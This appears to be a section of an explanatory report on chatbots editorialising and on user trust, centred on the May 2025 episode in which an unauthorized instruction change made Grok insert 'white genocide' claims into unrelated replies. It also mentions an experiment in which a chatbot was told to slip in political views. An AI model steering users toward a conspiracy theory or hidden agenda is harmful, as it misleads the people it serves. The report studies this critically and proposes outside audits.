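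Survey answers are hard to compare with these records. According to The Decoder, only 4% of people in the Digital News Report said they regularly click through to original sources. That is a share of people, whereas Pew's 1% is a share of page visits. Someone who opens a source once a day could truthfully say they click regularly and still ignore the sources under most answers.

Readers can't tell from a summary's links what it left out, so an ordinary search result may be a better check for omissions. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in Google's summaries did not appear on the first page of results. A reader who clicks an ordinary result may therefore miss the summary's source but find something the summary left out.

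### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X saw a much cruder kind of editorialising. Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers on X when people tag it in a public post, began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on other subjects. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that white people are being deliberately exterminated.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when someone asked Grok to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it replied with a paragraph about violence against white farmers and an anti-apartheid song. Grok called the claim of a white genocide "highly debated", which made a false story look like an open question. Thompson's (2025) *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* reports that when another user asked whether the politician Robert F.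 Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation, Grok wrote an equivocal paragraph about him and then added that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real".

Users could discover this without an audit because the replies were public and showed Grok giving the same answer to people who had asked about different things. Gizmodo published screenshots and guessed that the cause was related to Musk's recent posts about South Africa. JusticeInfo's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* reports that Grok also told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence because it can make one up, but here the company confirmed the main point.

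Grok's remarks about "white genocide" stopped within hours, and many of the replies disappeared. After ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. The person responsible bypassed the usual review of such changes, TechCentral (2025) reports. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

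In both this episode and the UBI experiment, someone changed a chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to wait for a suitable opening, whereas Grok answered a question about baseball with remarks about South Africa. Someone who had asked Grok about farm murders in South Africa might have read the same remarks as an ordinary answer. The episode shows that people notice editorialising when it is off the subject, but gives little evidence of whether they would notice it in a relevant answer. Editorialising is even harder to detect in private chats, because users can't see what the chatbot tells other people. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could regularly send a chatbot the same questions and look for sudden political changes in its replies.

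### Whether Grok lost its users' trust

No available figures isolate a lasting loss of trust or use. Exploding Topics, a marketing site, estimates that Grok had 117.5 million visits in April 2025, 125.7 million in May, 111.1 million in June and 153 million in July. The dip in June may not be a reaction to the scandal, since visits had fallen by more between March and April, before it happened. The July rise coincided with the release of a new model, Grok 4. The estimates also cover website traffic, whereas the offending replies appeared on X.

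People on X used Grok heavily later that summer. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August. In a sample of conversations from August to November, about 22% involved fact-checking, sometimes to settle a dispute between users. But the researchers began collecting data three months after the episode, so they could not compare use before and after it. xAI had also just opened Grok 4 to all X users, and an influx of new users could have hidden the loss of some existing ones.

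The best evidence of lost trust comes from Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026). In the United States, xAI's net trust (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) fell by 5.5 points in a year, the largest drop among ten leading AI brands. However, seven of the ten lost trust, so part of the fall may reflect a wider decline in trust in AI brands. xAI also had other scandals. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok began using that name in July 2025 and had engaged in Holocaust denial in May. A yearly poll about the company can't separate the effects of these events. Researchers would need to follow the same users from before the South Africa episode and compare them with users of another chatbot.

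People may have kept asking Grok because it was quick. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok typically replied in about a minute, while 84% of the posts never received a Community Note, a correction written by volunteers on X. Of the 968 posts that displayed a note, only 55 had one before a user first asked Grok. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so users who wanted to check the rest had to find the evidence themselves.
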